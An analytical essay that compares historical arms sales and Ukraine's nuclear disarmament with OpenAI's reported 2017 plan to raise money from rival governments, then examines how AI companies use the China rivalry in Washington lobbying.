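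Four of the committee's seven members wanted the government to take over much of the production of arms, but it never did. Nye accused the late President Wilson of having misled the country about the war, and Democratic leaders turned against the inquiry. The Senate Historical Office credits the inquiry with inspiring three neutrality acts. The first, in 1935, required American arms exporters to register and obtain licences, and provided for an embargo on arms to both sides once a war had begun.

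Historians have objected to the "merchants of death" account, arguing that arms makers followed government demand more than they created it. The naval race supports this view. Germany passed its first Naval Law in 1898, seven years before Coventry Ordnance Works existed, because Kaiser Wilhelm II and Admiral Tirpitz wanted a fleet that could compete with Britain's. The War and Navy Departments' encouragement of exports also supports it, since in that case officials were using the salesmen.

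The objection is stronger against the claim that companies cause rivalries than against the claim that they make rivalries more expensive. A government that already fears a rival still has to estimate the rival's strength, and it often knows less about foreign factories than the firms that compete with them do. Mulliner probably knew more about Krupp's mountings than most of the ministers he addressed, and his firm stood to gain if they believed the most alarming estimates.

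### The Khan network

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, ran most of the only large illicit market there has been in nuclear weapons. In the 1970s he worked in the Netherlands on centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to enrich it for reactors or bombs. He took the designs home, and from 1976 he led the laboratory at Kahuta that Pakistan had founded in response to India's first nuclear test. He built a network of suppliers in Europe and elsewhere to equip the laboratory, and later used many of the same people to sell abroad.

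A. Q. Khan's network sold centrifuge designs and parts to Iran from 1987. It also supplied North Korea with centrifuges, nearly two dozen according to Pakistan's former president Pervez Musharraf, possibly in exchange for missile technology. Libya was the largest customer. From 1997 it ordered parts for about 10,000 centrifuges and also received uranium gas and drawings of a bomb, at a reported total cost of around $100 million. In 1990 an intermediary who claimed to speak for Khan offered a bomb design to Iraq, which had fought an eight-year war with Iran until 1988. The Iraqis suspected a trap and did not buy, but if the offer was real, the network was prepared to supply both sides of that rivalry.

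Even so, Khan's sales were almost the reverse of an auction. A government will pay to keep a weapon from its rival only if it knows the weapon is for sale, and his business depended on secrecy. His customers paid for the equipment's value to them, and the states that would have paid most to prevent the sales never got an offer. The family of Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer who helped run the Libyan project, was a partial exception. His sons were also in the business, and the family reportedly took money from the CIA for information about it.

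Khan's network was also only partly private. Khan ran a state laboratory, and how much Pakistan's leaders and generals knew is still disputed. Private firms did much of the manufacturing, and at least some denied knowing what the parts were for. Scomi Precision Engineering, a Malaysian company that made components for Libya, denied any wrongdoing.

States stopped Khan's network after some sixteen years. American and British intelligence services had infiltrated it, and in October 2003 a ship carrying Malaysian-made components to Libya was diverted to Italy at their request. In December Libya agreed to give up its programme, and it later sent the equipment to the United States, along with extensive information about its suppliers. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. Musharraf pardoned him and kept him under house arrest for about five years. Despite the money Libya had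 spent, its programme was "in the very initial stages of development", according to Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the UN's nuclear inspectors.

### Who paid for Ukraine's warheads

Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* reports that Page Hedley, OpenAI's ethics adviser in 2017, summed up Greg Brockman's case for playing governments against each other as "It worked for nuclear weapons, why not AI?" The wording is Hedley's, not Brockman's. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders against each other* reports that OpenAI has dismissed the account of such a plan as "ridiculous". The comparison with nuclear weapons is still worth checking, regardless of who made it.

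Most of nuclear history does not fit the pattern of companies selling to rival states. Governments built the first arsenals themselves and hired companies as contractors. The chemical company du Pont, which Nye's committee had investigated, built the main American plutonium plant during the Second World War. It charged its costs plus a fee of one dollar, partly to avoid new accusations of war profiteering.

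Ukraine comes closest to a precedent. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads (for long-range missiles and bombers) and 2,500 smaller tactical ones were on Ukrainian soil, which made it the third-largest arsenal in the world. Ukraine sent all of them to Russia by June 1996. The main payments, as Pifer (2011), in *The Trilateral Process*, describes them, were these:

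| Who paid | Who received | Payment | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Ukraine | Reactor fuel | Uranium in the strategic warheads |
| Russia | Ukraine | $400–520 million of energy debt written off | Uranium in the tactical warheads |
| United States | Ukraine | At least $175 million | Dismantling missiles, silos and bombers |
| United States | Russia | $60 million in advance | Starting the fuel shipments |

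Much of this was payment for uranium or for scrapping weapons, rather than for relief from fear. The fuel was equal in value to the uranium in the warheads, minus the cost of processing it. The $175 million went towards scrapping weapons that Ukraine could not afford to scrap. The $60 million was an early payment for uranium that the United States had already agreed to buy from Russia. American officials had pointed out to Moscow that it was unlikely to collect the debt anyway.

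Washington and Moscow both wanted the warheads in Russia, so they did not bid against each other. Some American officials thought a nuclear-armed Ukraine would be a useful check on Moscow, but James Baker, the secretary of state, wanted only one nuclear power to emerge from the Soviet Union, and his view won. Both governments feared that Ukraine would keep the weapons. Unlike the seller in the auction model, Ukraine never threatened to supply a buyer's rival.

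Ukraine gained something by holding out. In September 1993 its president, Leonid Kravchuk, agreed a deal with Russia at Massandra in Crimea, but it soon collapsed amid complaints in Kyiv that he had given up too much for too little. That November the Ukrainian parliament claimed that the country had to eliminate only 36 per cent of its launchers and 42 per cent of its warheads, and it demanded payment for the tactical weapons, which had already left the country. Russia had refused to send fuel in exchange for them. It now agreed to write off debt instead, but President Yeltsin made the promise in a private letter because Moscow, as the buyer, was afraid that other former Soviet republics would ask for the same.

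Ukraine's threat to keep the weapons was partly a bluff. Shortly after independence, officers and officials met to work out what an independent nuclear force would require, and concluded that it would cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions. Many of the warheads and missiles would reach the end of their service life within the decade. The government kept quiet about the review, and Pifer suggests that publishing it could have weakened Kyiv's bargaining position. The United States also put pressure on Ukraine. When Kravchuk had second thoughts in January 1994, two days before the signing, President Clinton told him that backing out risked major damage to relations with the United States.

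In return for giving up its nuclear weapons, Ukraine cared most about getting a promise of security. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect its independence and borders. American officials insisted on the English word "assurances" rather than "guarantees" because they did not want a legally binding duty to defend Ukraine. By the time Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine had already given up the weapons and could not withhold them in response. The Kyiv Independent has since quoted an analyst who thinks nuclear weapons could have helped Ukraine resist such an invasion.

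If Brockman did have Ukraine in mind, the seller in his example was a government whose own troops guarded the warheads, a protection that a company would not have. Ukraine could refuse two nuclear powers for a couple of years, at some risk, and it eventually got fuel, debt relief, help with scrapping the weapons and a promise that one of the buyers later broke.

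## OpenAI's 2017 proposal to raise money from rival governments

In July 2017, a few months before nuclear weapons came up at OpenAI as a precedent for selling AI, the lab had 55 employees and 600 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train AI models. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, wrote to Brockman and to Elon Musk, then the lab's main donor, that it needed 5,000 GPUs as soon as possible. He estimated that the hardware would cost up to $12 million, plus $5–6 million to run over the next year. He also thought the hardware for AGI would eventually cost less than $10 billion, and he called funding the biggest factor outside the founders' direct control.

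These figures come from emails that OpenAI published in December 2024 in reply to Musk's lawsuit. In the summer of 2017, he and the other founders had agreed that the lab needed a for-profit company. Talks about forming one broke down in September because Musk wanted a majority of the shares and control of the company. On 20 September he wrote that he would give no more money until Brockman and Sutskever firmly committed to staying at a non-profit OpenAI. By the autumn, the lab believed it needed billions, and its largest donor had stopped giving money or was threatening to stop.

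In July, Musk forwarded a news article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and commented that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work. Brockman agreed and listed three stages for the lab: a non-profit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company with its own hardware from 2018, and finally "Government project (when: ??)". He probably meant a project with one government, presumably the American one, because "project" does not suggest several governments bidding against each other. But months before anyone proposed an auction, he evidently expected a state to take part. Meanwhile, Altman was asking US intelligence officials for billions of dollars to keep up with China.

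### From arms control to fundraising

Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, had hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise the lab on policy and ethics. In the autumn of 2017 Hedley gave its leaders a presentation on avoiding a catastrophic arms race. He suggested a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body resembling NATO. The Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished describes much the same proposal, in which OpenAI would first coordinate the companies and the US government would join later.

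Hedley's coalition would have brought in no money. He told the New Yorker, for an April 2026 article on Altman, that Brockman didn't see how the coalition would help OpenAI beat its competitors and kept asking how the lab could raise more money and win. According to the New Yorker, Brockman suggested instead that the lab could make money from the rivalry between great powers, including China and Russia, possibly by getting them to bid against each other. Hedley was aghast at the idea of selling Putin what might be the most destructive technology ever invented. He said the others did not dispute that they were discussing this.

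People at OpenAI called the idea the "countries plan". Jack Clark, then the lab's policy director, told the New Yorker that Brockman wanted to set up "a prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding". Clark added that this "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous". According to the article, as quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, executives grew more excited about the plan and explained it at a company meeting. A junior researcher who was there remembers thinking that it was completely insane. The executives also discussed the plan with at least one potential donor, but none of the accounts mentions an offer to a government.

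The executives dropped the plan later that month, after several employees talked about quitting. According to the Journal, Amodei also considered leaving because he thought selling AGI to powers such as Russia and China was close to treason. Hedley thinks Altman was more concerned about losing staff than about the danger of a war between great powers.

OpenAI could not easily spare people. Sutskever had written in July that the number of smart people trying out ideas was now the lab's bottleneck, and he wanted 80 employees by January. The Journal reports that OpenAI had about 60 employees before Musk demanded a list of everyone's contributions, which led to layoffs of between 10% and 20%. Five resignations from a staff of 60 would have meant losing one person in twelve. The layoffs had also left many employees with little faith in Brockman and Sutskever, so they would have met any plan from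 either man with some distrust.

The dates are a little uncertain. Futurism's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan* retells the New Yorker's story but has the plan ending "months later", perhaps counting from Brockman's first suggestion. Amodei wrote an email against the plan in December 2017. On 31 January 2018, Brockman emailed Musk about the lab's fundraising and mentioned people who wanted to donate or invest, but no governments. By then the founders had also considered and given up an initial coin offering, a sale of newly created digital tokens to the public. The plan had therefore probably been abandoned by that date, but Brockman might have had other reasons for not mentioning it to Musk, and OpenAI has blacked out parts of the correspondence.

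### Where the accounts disagree

The story first became public in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired that year, told it on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Al-Sibai's *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War* quotes him as saying he heard it "from multiple people". He did not claim to have witnessed any of it. The Journal and the New Yorker reported the story in early 2026.

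In September 2026 the Atlantic published an article by the journalist Kevin Roose, which draws on his book *The AGI Chronicles*. According to 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), Roose interviewed more than 150 people and obtained internal emails and chat records. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reports in its summary of the article that he had five sources for the proposal to raise money from rival governments.

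| Account | Who proposed it | Which governments would pay | How far it went | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | OpenAI's leadership | United States, China, Russia | Leaders laid out a plan | Not stated |
| Wall Street Journal, 2026 | Brockman | Nuclear powers of the UN Security Council | Staff discussed it briefly | Not stated |
| New Yorker, April 2026 | Brockman | World powers, including China and Russia | Company meeting, talk with a potential donor | Employees talked about quitting |
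| Atlantic, September 2026 | Brockman and Sutskever | United States, China, Russia and possibly others | Executives considered an auction | Microsoft invested |
| OpenAI's denials, 2026 | Nobody proposed a sale | None | Brief, general talk about international cooperation | Not stated |

Accounts differ only slightly on who proposed the plan. Every account that names anyone includes Brockman, and only the Atlantic adds Sutskever. But the two men were running the lab together and had jointly negotiated with Musk in September, so it would be odd if Sutskever had known nothing about the plan.

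The lists of buyers also overlap, since the nuclear powers on the Security Council are the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, but the purposes differ more. When Amodei asked Brockman which governments he had in mind, Brockman reportedly chose these powers to avoid destabilising the world order. This suggests selling to all five and preserving the balance between them, whereas in a bidding war each government pays because it fears the balance will tip against it.

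The Atlantic's version may explain how both descriptions arose. According to summaries by udn and 量子位, the plan began as an international consortium in which states would develop AGI together, share its benefits and manage its risks, then became a scheme in which the United States, China and Russia would compete for rights to OpenAI's future technology. If so, people would remember either a partnership of great powers or an auction, depending on when they heard the idea. The early version also resembles Hedley's own proposal, with money added. It's possible, though, that executives just preferred to describe the plan as a consortium afterwards.

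OpenAI's denials are more consistent with the consortium than with the auction. According to PC Gamer, OpenAI called the New Yorker's description "ridiculous" and said that people had only discussed, "at a high level", frameworks for encouraging cooperation between nations. It conceded somewhat more to the Atlantic, saying that it had briefly considered becoming an international collaborative project but had never considered selling AGI to any country.

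A company could truthfully make that last statement even if it had considered taking money for something less than a sale. 量子位 describes the prize as priority in using AGI, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West* (2026) describes it as access to AGI. Selling a government priority access differs from selling it the system, though a rival government might not care much about the distinction.

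According to thezvi, Brockman's defence is that he was not serious, which amounts to admitting that he made the suggestion. Brainstorming does produce outlandish ideas, and Hedley at first hoped this one would go away. But the New Yorker reports that executives took the plan to a company meeting and raised it with a donor, which a joke would not explain. If that report is right, it supports thezvi's conclusion that they were rather serious about the plan.

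The accounts of how the plan ended are harder to reconcile. Wallstreetcn and udn both report that OpenAI shelved it because Microsoft got involved. The emails from this period first mention Microsoft on 17 December 2018, when Altman told Musk that he was working on a deal to move the lab's computing from Google to Microsoft. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. If OpenAI dropped the plan around the end of 2017, Microsoft got involved at least a year too late to be the reason.

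Altman also told Musk in December 2018 that OpenAI should have enough money for about two more years, even if it grew fast. The lab had evidently got through 2018 without selling anything to governments or taking money from Microsoft. Most likely, the threatened resignations stopped the plan, and Microsoft's later investment removed any reason to revive it. But the Journal wrote that people only "briefly batted around" the idea, so executives may have been losing interest anyway.

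### How far to trust the witnesses

Several of the people telling this story now compete with OpenAI, and a story in which OpenAI's president wanted to sell AGI to Putin is very useful to them. Clark and Amodei left to co-found Anthropic. Clark runs the Anthropic Institute, which studies the economic and social effects of advanced AI, according to Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026), an article about Anthropic's founders and its stock-market flotation. Amodei has likened OpenAI and other competitors to tobacco companies in conversations with colleagues, the Journal reports, and people inside Anthropic call their company the "healthy alternative".

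Hedley has no reported role at Anthropic, but Amodei hired him, and he was telling the New Yorker about the man who had rejected his proposal. Aschenbrenner had a different grievance. He says OpenAI fired him after he warned its leaders about Chinese espionage, and the company disputes his characterisation of its work. But he described a bidding war between the United States, China and Russia almost two years before the New Yorker did, so journalists did not invent the story in 2026. He may still have heard it from the same former colleagues who later spoke to them.

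OpenAI and Brockman have at least as much reason to play down the plan. The company now does classified work for the Pentagon, and Brockman has given $25 million to a super PAC that supports Trump. Neither would gain from admitting that OpenAI once thought of China and Russia as customers.

All three articles also drew on the same small group, since only about 60 people worked at OpenAI in 2017, so they are not independent confirmations. Reporters who ask the same few people will get similar answers even if those people misremember.

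Documents from the time are better evidence, and the New Yorker cites some for the countries plan. It also used notes Amodei kept about his conflicts with Altman. If the records of the countries plan are also his, they show what he thought at the time but don't independently confirm his account.

The most useful document known so far is an email Amodei sent to Brockman, Sutskever and other executives in December 2017. According to Wallstreetcn's summary, he argued that the plan would worsen an arms race rather than reduce it, could lead to human-rights atrocities and would damage OpenAI's moral legitimacy. According to 量子位, he added that OpenAI might lose control over how AGI was used, and asked how a lab that traded future access for money could still claim to serve all of humanity.

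Amodei wrote this email three years before he left OpenAI, when he had no rival company to promote. People rarely send their bosses moral objections to a plan nobody has proposed, so the email is good evidence that the plan existed and that Amodei took it seriously. It is weaker evidence of what Brockman intended, because opponents tend to describe a plan in its worst form. Brockman's reply, if he wrote one, or the slides from the company meeting would be stronger evidence.

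The emails that OpenAI released in the dispute with Musk do not mention the countries plan. Their silence is weak evidence against the story, because OpenAI chose the emails to show that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company, and a proposal to sell AGI to Russia would not have helped its case. The emails do support the background to the story, including OpenAI's shortage of money, its search for unusual ways to raise it, and Brockman's expectation that the lab would become a government project.

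On this evidence, Brockman very probably suggested raising money from rival governments, and other executives probably took the idea further than OpenAI admits. It is much less certain whether they ever settled on an auction with rules and a prize.

### Would the auction have worked?

The prisoner's dilemma that Clark described matches the auction that Jehiel and colleagues analyzed, in which governments pay although all of them would be better off if none did. But Clark was describing Brockman's goal long after the proposal, and Brockman may have had something much vaguer in mind.

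The version in the Journal would have worked differently. In the earlier two-state example, supplying both states brought in the least money unless owning the technology protected each from the other. If the great powers would deter each other with AGI, as they do with nuclear weapons, supplying all of them could be both the most profitable and the least destabilising choice. Brockman's reported reason for choosing the Security Council's nuclear powers is close to this argument.

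Either way, OpenAI had nothing to deliver. Sutskever wrote in July 2017 that several key ideas for AGI were still missing, though he saw a real chance of reaching it within several years, given enough hardware. A government would have had to discount its payment to allow for the chance that OpenAI would fail. If it put the probability of success at one in twenty, the seller's possible revenues in the example would fall from 60, 40 and 20 to 3, 2 and 1. Brockman did have some success in raising people's estimates of that probability. He told Musk in January 2018 that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years. These people were possible donors and investors, and a defence ministry might have been harder to persuade.

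The most profitable strategy, being paid to supply nobody, also fails when the technology does not exist yet. Ukraine's warheads existed whether or not anyone paid, but OpenAI could build AGI only with billions of dollars from somebody else. A government that paid it to keep AGI from a rival would therefore have been funding the thing it feared. It would have done better to persuade the other governments not to pay either. This is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the governments could escape it more easily, because the danger would not exist until one of them had spent a lot of money.

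Google was another possible seller. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's research groups, had about 100,000 GPUs, more than 160 times as many as OpenAI. Musk wrote in January 2018 that OpenAI was on a path to certain failure relative to Google. A government that had bought exclusive rights from OpenAI could still have lost the race to Google. And if the hardware for AGI really cost less than $10 billion, a great power could have paid for its own programme, so it would probably not have paid OpenAI much more than that for a promise of AGI.

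Wallstreetcn relays Brockman and Sutskever's reported reasoning that AGI matters so much for national security that governments will sooner or later take it from private companies, so OpenAI might as well sell it now and use the money for development. In udn's summary of the same article, the worry was that OpenAI might have to hand its technology to foreign leaders such as Xi and Putin. One person who heard the presentation remembered it as a strange start-up pitch that ended with governments paying for everything.

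The argument undermines the price it was meant to justify. If the United States could take AGI from OpenAI, Russia and China would be paying for something that the United States might seize before delivery, and the United States would have little reason to outbid them. It might still have paid to get the research done sooner, but that would have been an ordinary research contract that didn't require Russia or China to take part.

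The auction model also assumes that the seller is a single actor who can carry out any threat. OpenAI's threat would have been to give AGI to whichever government a refusing state feared most, but the employees who would have had to build it could quit, and some were ready to do so before any government had heard of the plan. This is the only assumption that events tested, and it failed immediately. The others would probably have failed later, so the employees may have saved OpenAI from embarrassment as well as stopping something dangerous.

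OpenAI earned nothing from the countries plan, and the plan may have hurt the company later. Amodei stayed in 2018 after Altman promised him that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, but udn lists the plan among the reasons he eventually left. The Journal also describes many quarrels over the next three years about credit, promotions and who could work on language models. He and Clark were among the group that left at the end of 2020. By early 2026, the company they founded was worth more than $300 billion and was competing with OpenAI to go public first.

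## The China argument in Washington

In the year of the countries plan, Altman was already using fear of China to ask his own government for money. This is easier than running an auction between governments, because the company doesn't have to threaten anyone or deal with Beijing, and its employees are much less likely to see it as treason.

### An "AGI Manhattan Project"

According to a New Yorker investigation retold by Futurism, Sam Altman began telling US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a state programme like the one that built the first atomic bombs. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. When officials asked for his source, he replied, "I've heard things." One official looked into the claim and concluded it was "just being used as a sales pitch". Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting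 To Secure Billions From US Government* that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme.

Futurism writes that the official thought Altman had made it all up, but the official's quoted words don't go that far. People sometimes pass on rumours they half believe when doing so helps them raise money. That summer, China had also published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and someone in a hurry could have exaggerated a public industrial plan into a secret crash programme. Both retellings rely on one magazine article and an anonymous official, so Altman's intent remains uncertain.

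OpenAI did not get its billions from the government. The claim about a secret Chinese programme was unusually easy to check, because intelligence agencies look for such programmes. Later versions of the argument started from public facts about China and drew conclusions that are much harder to test.

### OpenAI's requests of March 2025

In early 2025 the White House asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan. Lehane, OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, replied on 13 March with fifteen pages of proposals (Lehane 2025). Less than two months earlier, DeepSeek had released R1, a Chinese model that rivalled the best American ones at a low price. Lehane describes R1 as "at best on par with several US models" but also treats it as a sign that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing". He cites competition with China as a reason for all five groups of proposals.

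State legislators had introduced 781 AI bills that year, and OpenAI wanted relief from state AI laws for companies that joined a voluntary partnership with the federal government. The companies would share what they learned and, where appropriate, give officials access to their models. In return, they would get protection from liability and from state rules on the safety of frontier models, such as those proposed in California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. OpenAI argued that each new state law helps China, because states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones.

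This argument has some merit, since a Chinese developer that offers its model as a free download may have no American office to fine. But a company with customers in fifty states would prefer a single set of rules even if China had no AI industry. The request would therefore help OpenAI but do little to counter China.

OpenAI had more money at stake in the copyright request. The New York Times and many authors were suing it for copying their work without permission. OpenAI asked the government to protect training on copyrighted material as fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's consent. The company wrote that if Chinese developers could use all the data they liked and American ones could not, "the race for AI is effectively over".

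That conclusion doesn't follow, because without fair use American companies could still buy licences for much of the material. They would mostly lose money rather than data, although the sums might be very large and some owners would refuse to sell or be impossible to find. Chinese developers would gain only to the extent that the extra cost slowed American ones down, whereas OpenAI would save the whole cost of the licences if fair use applied.

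OpenAI wanted to amend the AI diffusion rule, an export control that the Biden administration had published in January 2025. The rule sorted countries into three tiers and capped the number of advanced chips that most of them could import. OpenAI proposed to move many more countries into the top tier, remove the caps there and keep China in the bottom one. It also wanted Washington to coordinate global bans on Chinese AI infrastructure, including Huawei's chips. The submission describes the whole world except China and its few allies as a "Total Addressable Market". OpenAI did not offer its services in China, so the bans would have removed competitors elsewhere without losing it any customers there. Two months after the submission, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries to sell in the market it had described.

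On infrastructure, OpenAI warned in its submission that hundreds of billions of dollars were waiting to be invested in AI projects and would go to Chinese-backed ones unless the United States moved fast. OpenAI asked for loans, tax credits and government commitments to buy computing capacity. It also wanted priority orders for turbines and transformers, and a national-security waiver from environmental review in special AI zones. Stargate, its own data-centre programme, stood to benefit from nearly all of these. The warning was overstated, because US rules had restricted American investment in Chinese AI since that January, and some of the waiting money could not legally have gone to China.

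The last group of requests, on the government's own use of AI, depends least on the China argument, because slow purchasing inconveniences agencies regardless of who the country's rivals are. Federal security approval for cloud software took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the private sector. OpenAI proposed temporary waivers that would let agencies use new products about a year sooner. It also asked for federal money for custom models trained on classified data.

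### Open models and distillation

Other American companies have also cited rivalry with China, but to argue for different policies. In a public letter in July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, because Chinese spies could steal files small enough to fit on a thumb drive. He said secrecy would only deprive America's allies and smaller companies of good models. Axios reports that in July 2026 he presented widely available AI as a safeguard against control by a few companies and governments. Huang's letter that month, which Meta also signed, was titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership".

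The strongest part of the case is that developers will build on whatever good model is free. If the best free models are Chinese, Chinese companies will shape the tools and standards the rest of the world uses. But Meta earns its money from advertising, and Zuckerberg wrote in the 2024 letter that selling access to models was not its business. Giving models away costs Meta little revenue and undercuts companies that sell access, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

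Anthropic draws the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. In a January 2026 essay, summarised in Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*, Dario Amodei argued that democracies must outpace autocracies and that controls on chip exports to China were vital. In July 2026 he also asked for tighter controls on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a rival's outputs. The developer gains some of the rival's ability without repeating the research, and needs fewer chips to do it.

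A few days before Amodei's next essay, in September 2026, the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models, including Anthropic's Claude. According to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless, said many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

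Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, argues that distillation as Amodei describes it is a commercial concern and no threat to national security. Anthropic certainly has a commercial concern, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that many users have moved from expensive American models to cheaper ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. But if distillation lets Chinese companies make up for the chips they can't buy, it also weakens the export controls, so the same act does both commercial and security harm. How much it harms security depends on how much of the Chinese models' ability comes from distillation, and neither side has published good evidence of that.

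Chip controls also benefit Anthropic, since they slow its Chinese competitors and leave more chips for American buyers. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Yann LeCun, who long led AI research at Meta, accused Anthropic of stoking fear to win rules that would hurt open models. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, made a similar charge. Amodei rejects it. The best evidence for his sincerity is that Anthropic gave up revenue in September 2025, when it stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership, including those based outside China. One of its executives put the loss in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. However, the ban also helped Anthropic by making distillation harder.

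### What Washington granted

The White House published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. The table compares OpenAI's requests with what the government did in 2025 and with what officials had wanted before March.

| OpenAI's request | What the government did | Earlier official support |
|---|---|---|
| Override state AI laws | The Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove a ten-year freeze on such laws from a budget bill; in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court | Dislike of regulation, but no settled plan to override the states |
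| Loosen the diffusion rule but keep its tiers | The Commerce Department scrapped the whole rule in May | Republicans in Congress had criticised the rule |
| Protect training as fair use | The plan had no such measure; Trump said companies could not pay for every article they used | No announced policy |
| Speed up data-centre building | An executive order in July called for faster permits and lighter environmental review | Biden had offered federal land for data centres, and Trump had declared an energy emergency |
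| Buy more AI | The Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each with four developers | The Pentagon's AI budget requests had been rising since 2021 |

OpenAI mostly got what officials already wanted. Seven weeks before OpenAI sent its submission, Trump had made "global dominance" in AI official policy, and Lehane quoted that policy at the top of the document. The submission also describes some of its financing ideas, including a sovereign wealth fund, as solutions "already proposed by this Administration". A company that recommends plans the government already has will look influential when the government carries them out.

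OpenAI's requests were less successful when people in Washington objected. The diffusion rule had powerful opponents, including Nvidia, which lobbied for its repeal, and the government did not keep the tiers that OpenAI liked. Many Republican senators and governors wanted states to stay free to regulate AI, and the warning about China did not persuade enough of them. Trump's December 2025 order helped, but it could not repeal state laws. OpenAI had noted in a footnote to its submission that overriding them would take an act of Congress. Leading the Future, a super PAC with industry funding, has since campaigned for a single federal standard.

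The contracts are poor evidence that the warnings worked. The Pentagon set the same maximum value for all four developers' contracts, although they disagreed about open models and chip controls, so it does not seem to have rewarded any one company's account of China. The Action Plan also encouraged open models, which Meta favored, and called for stricter enforcement of chip controls, which Anthropic favored, though Trump later let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip than before.

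Companies may still have influenced what officials wanted in the first place. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the United States could run such a programme, notes that people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years before Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher, brought it to a wide audience in June 2024. Altman had reportedly warned of a Chinese Manhattan Project seven years before the commission's recommendation, though nobody could find one. It isn't possible to tell how far the commission drew on the industry, on Aschenbrenner or on its own reading of China. But given the order of events, an official's support for a policy doesn't prove that companies had no influence on it.

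### How close China is, and what it wants

The China argument assumes that China is close behind and racing for the same thing. The evidence that it is close is quite good. Kimi K3 nearly matches the best American models, and KPBS reports that Chinese models are often cheaper than American ones and by some measures just as capable. But Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that two American companies dominate the frontier and that China is too far behind to threaten them.

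Amodei's estimate falls in between. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he put the American lead in November 2026 at rarely more than six to twelve months. This estimate suits his policy, because a much longer lead would make export controls seem unnecessary and a much shorter one would make any slowdown seem reckless. It is still a plausible reading of the benchmarks. Observers may disagree so much because they look at different things. A model can come close to the frontier in tests even if its maker has far fewer chips to serve customers or train the next model.

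There is less evidence that China is racing towards AGI. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that China's strategy puts long-term development goals first and that American companies are the ones pursuing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). A national plan of August 2025 fits this description. It set targets for spreading AI through industry, public services and daily life, with AI agents and smart devices in use across more than 70% of the areas it covers by 2027. Lehane's letter mentions American progress towards AGI and China's wish to overtake "by 2030" in the same sentence, but the Chinese plan with a 2030 target aims for leadership in AI generally and does not set AGI as a goal.

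However, a government's plan doesn't bind every company in the country, and DeepSeek's founder has said that AGI is his goal. China's AI could also worry its neighbours without being AGI. Shultz, who is hostile to Amodei, accepts that China uses AI for censorship and predictive policing, and assumes that its army has found alarming uses for it too. OpenAI's claim that China wants to win at AI is true. But most of the urgency in the China argument comes from the claim that China is racing to build one decisive machine, and the evidence for that is weak.

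### Whether the warnings feed the race

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that talk of a race can draw China into one. This could happen because Chinese officials read what American executives and politicians write. If they conclude that the United States wants a lead that no rival could undo, they have reason to spend more and share less. American companies can then cite that response as proof that the talk of a race was right.

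Their public replies to Amodei in September 2026 fit the first half of this account. According to KPBS, a senior Chinese security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hold back other countries' innovation. In his January essay, as The Decoder describes it, Amodei wanted democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A Chinese security official who read that could easily see American AI as a weapon.

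There is little evidence for the second half of the argument, that China races harder because of what Americans say. American rhetoric has coincided with American export controls, and a country that can't buy chips will build its own whatever Americans say about it. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, cites a study which found that hostile descriptions of an adversary make the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat, though he acknowledges that it didn't test political leaders. He allows that Amodei may be right about China, but suggests talking about dangers that both countries recognise, as the Americans and Soviets did in their arms talks.

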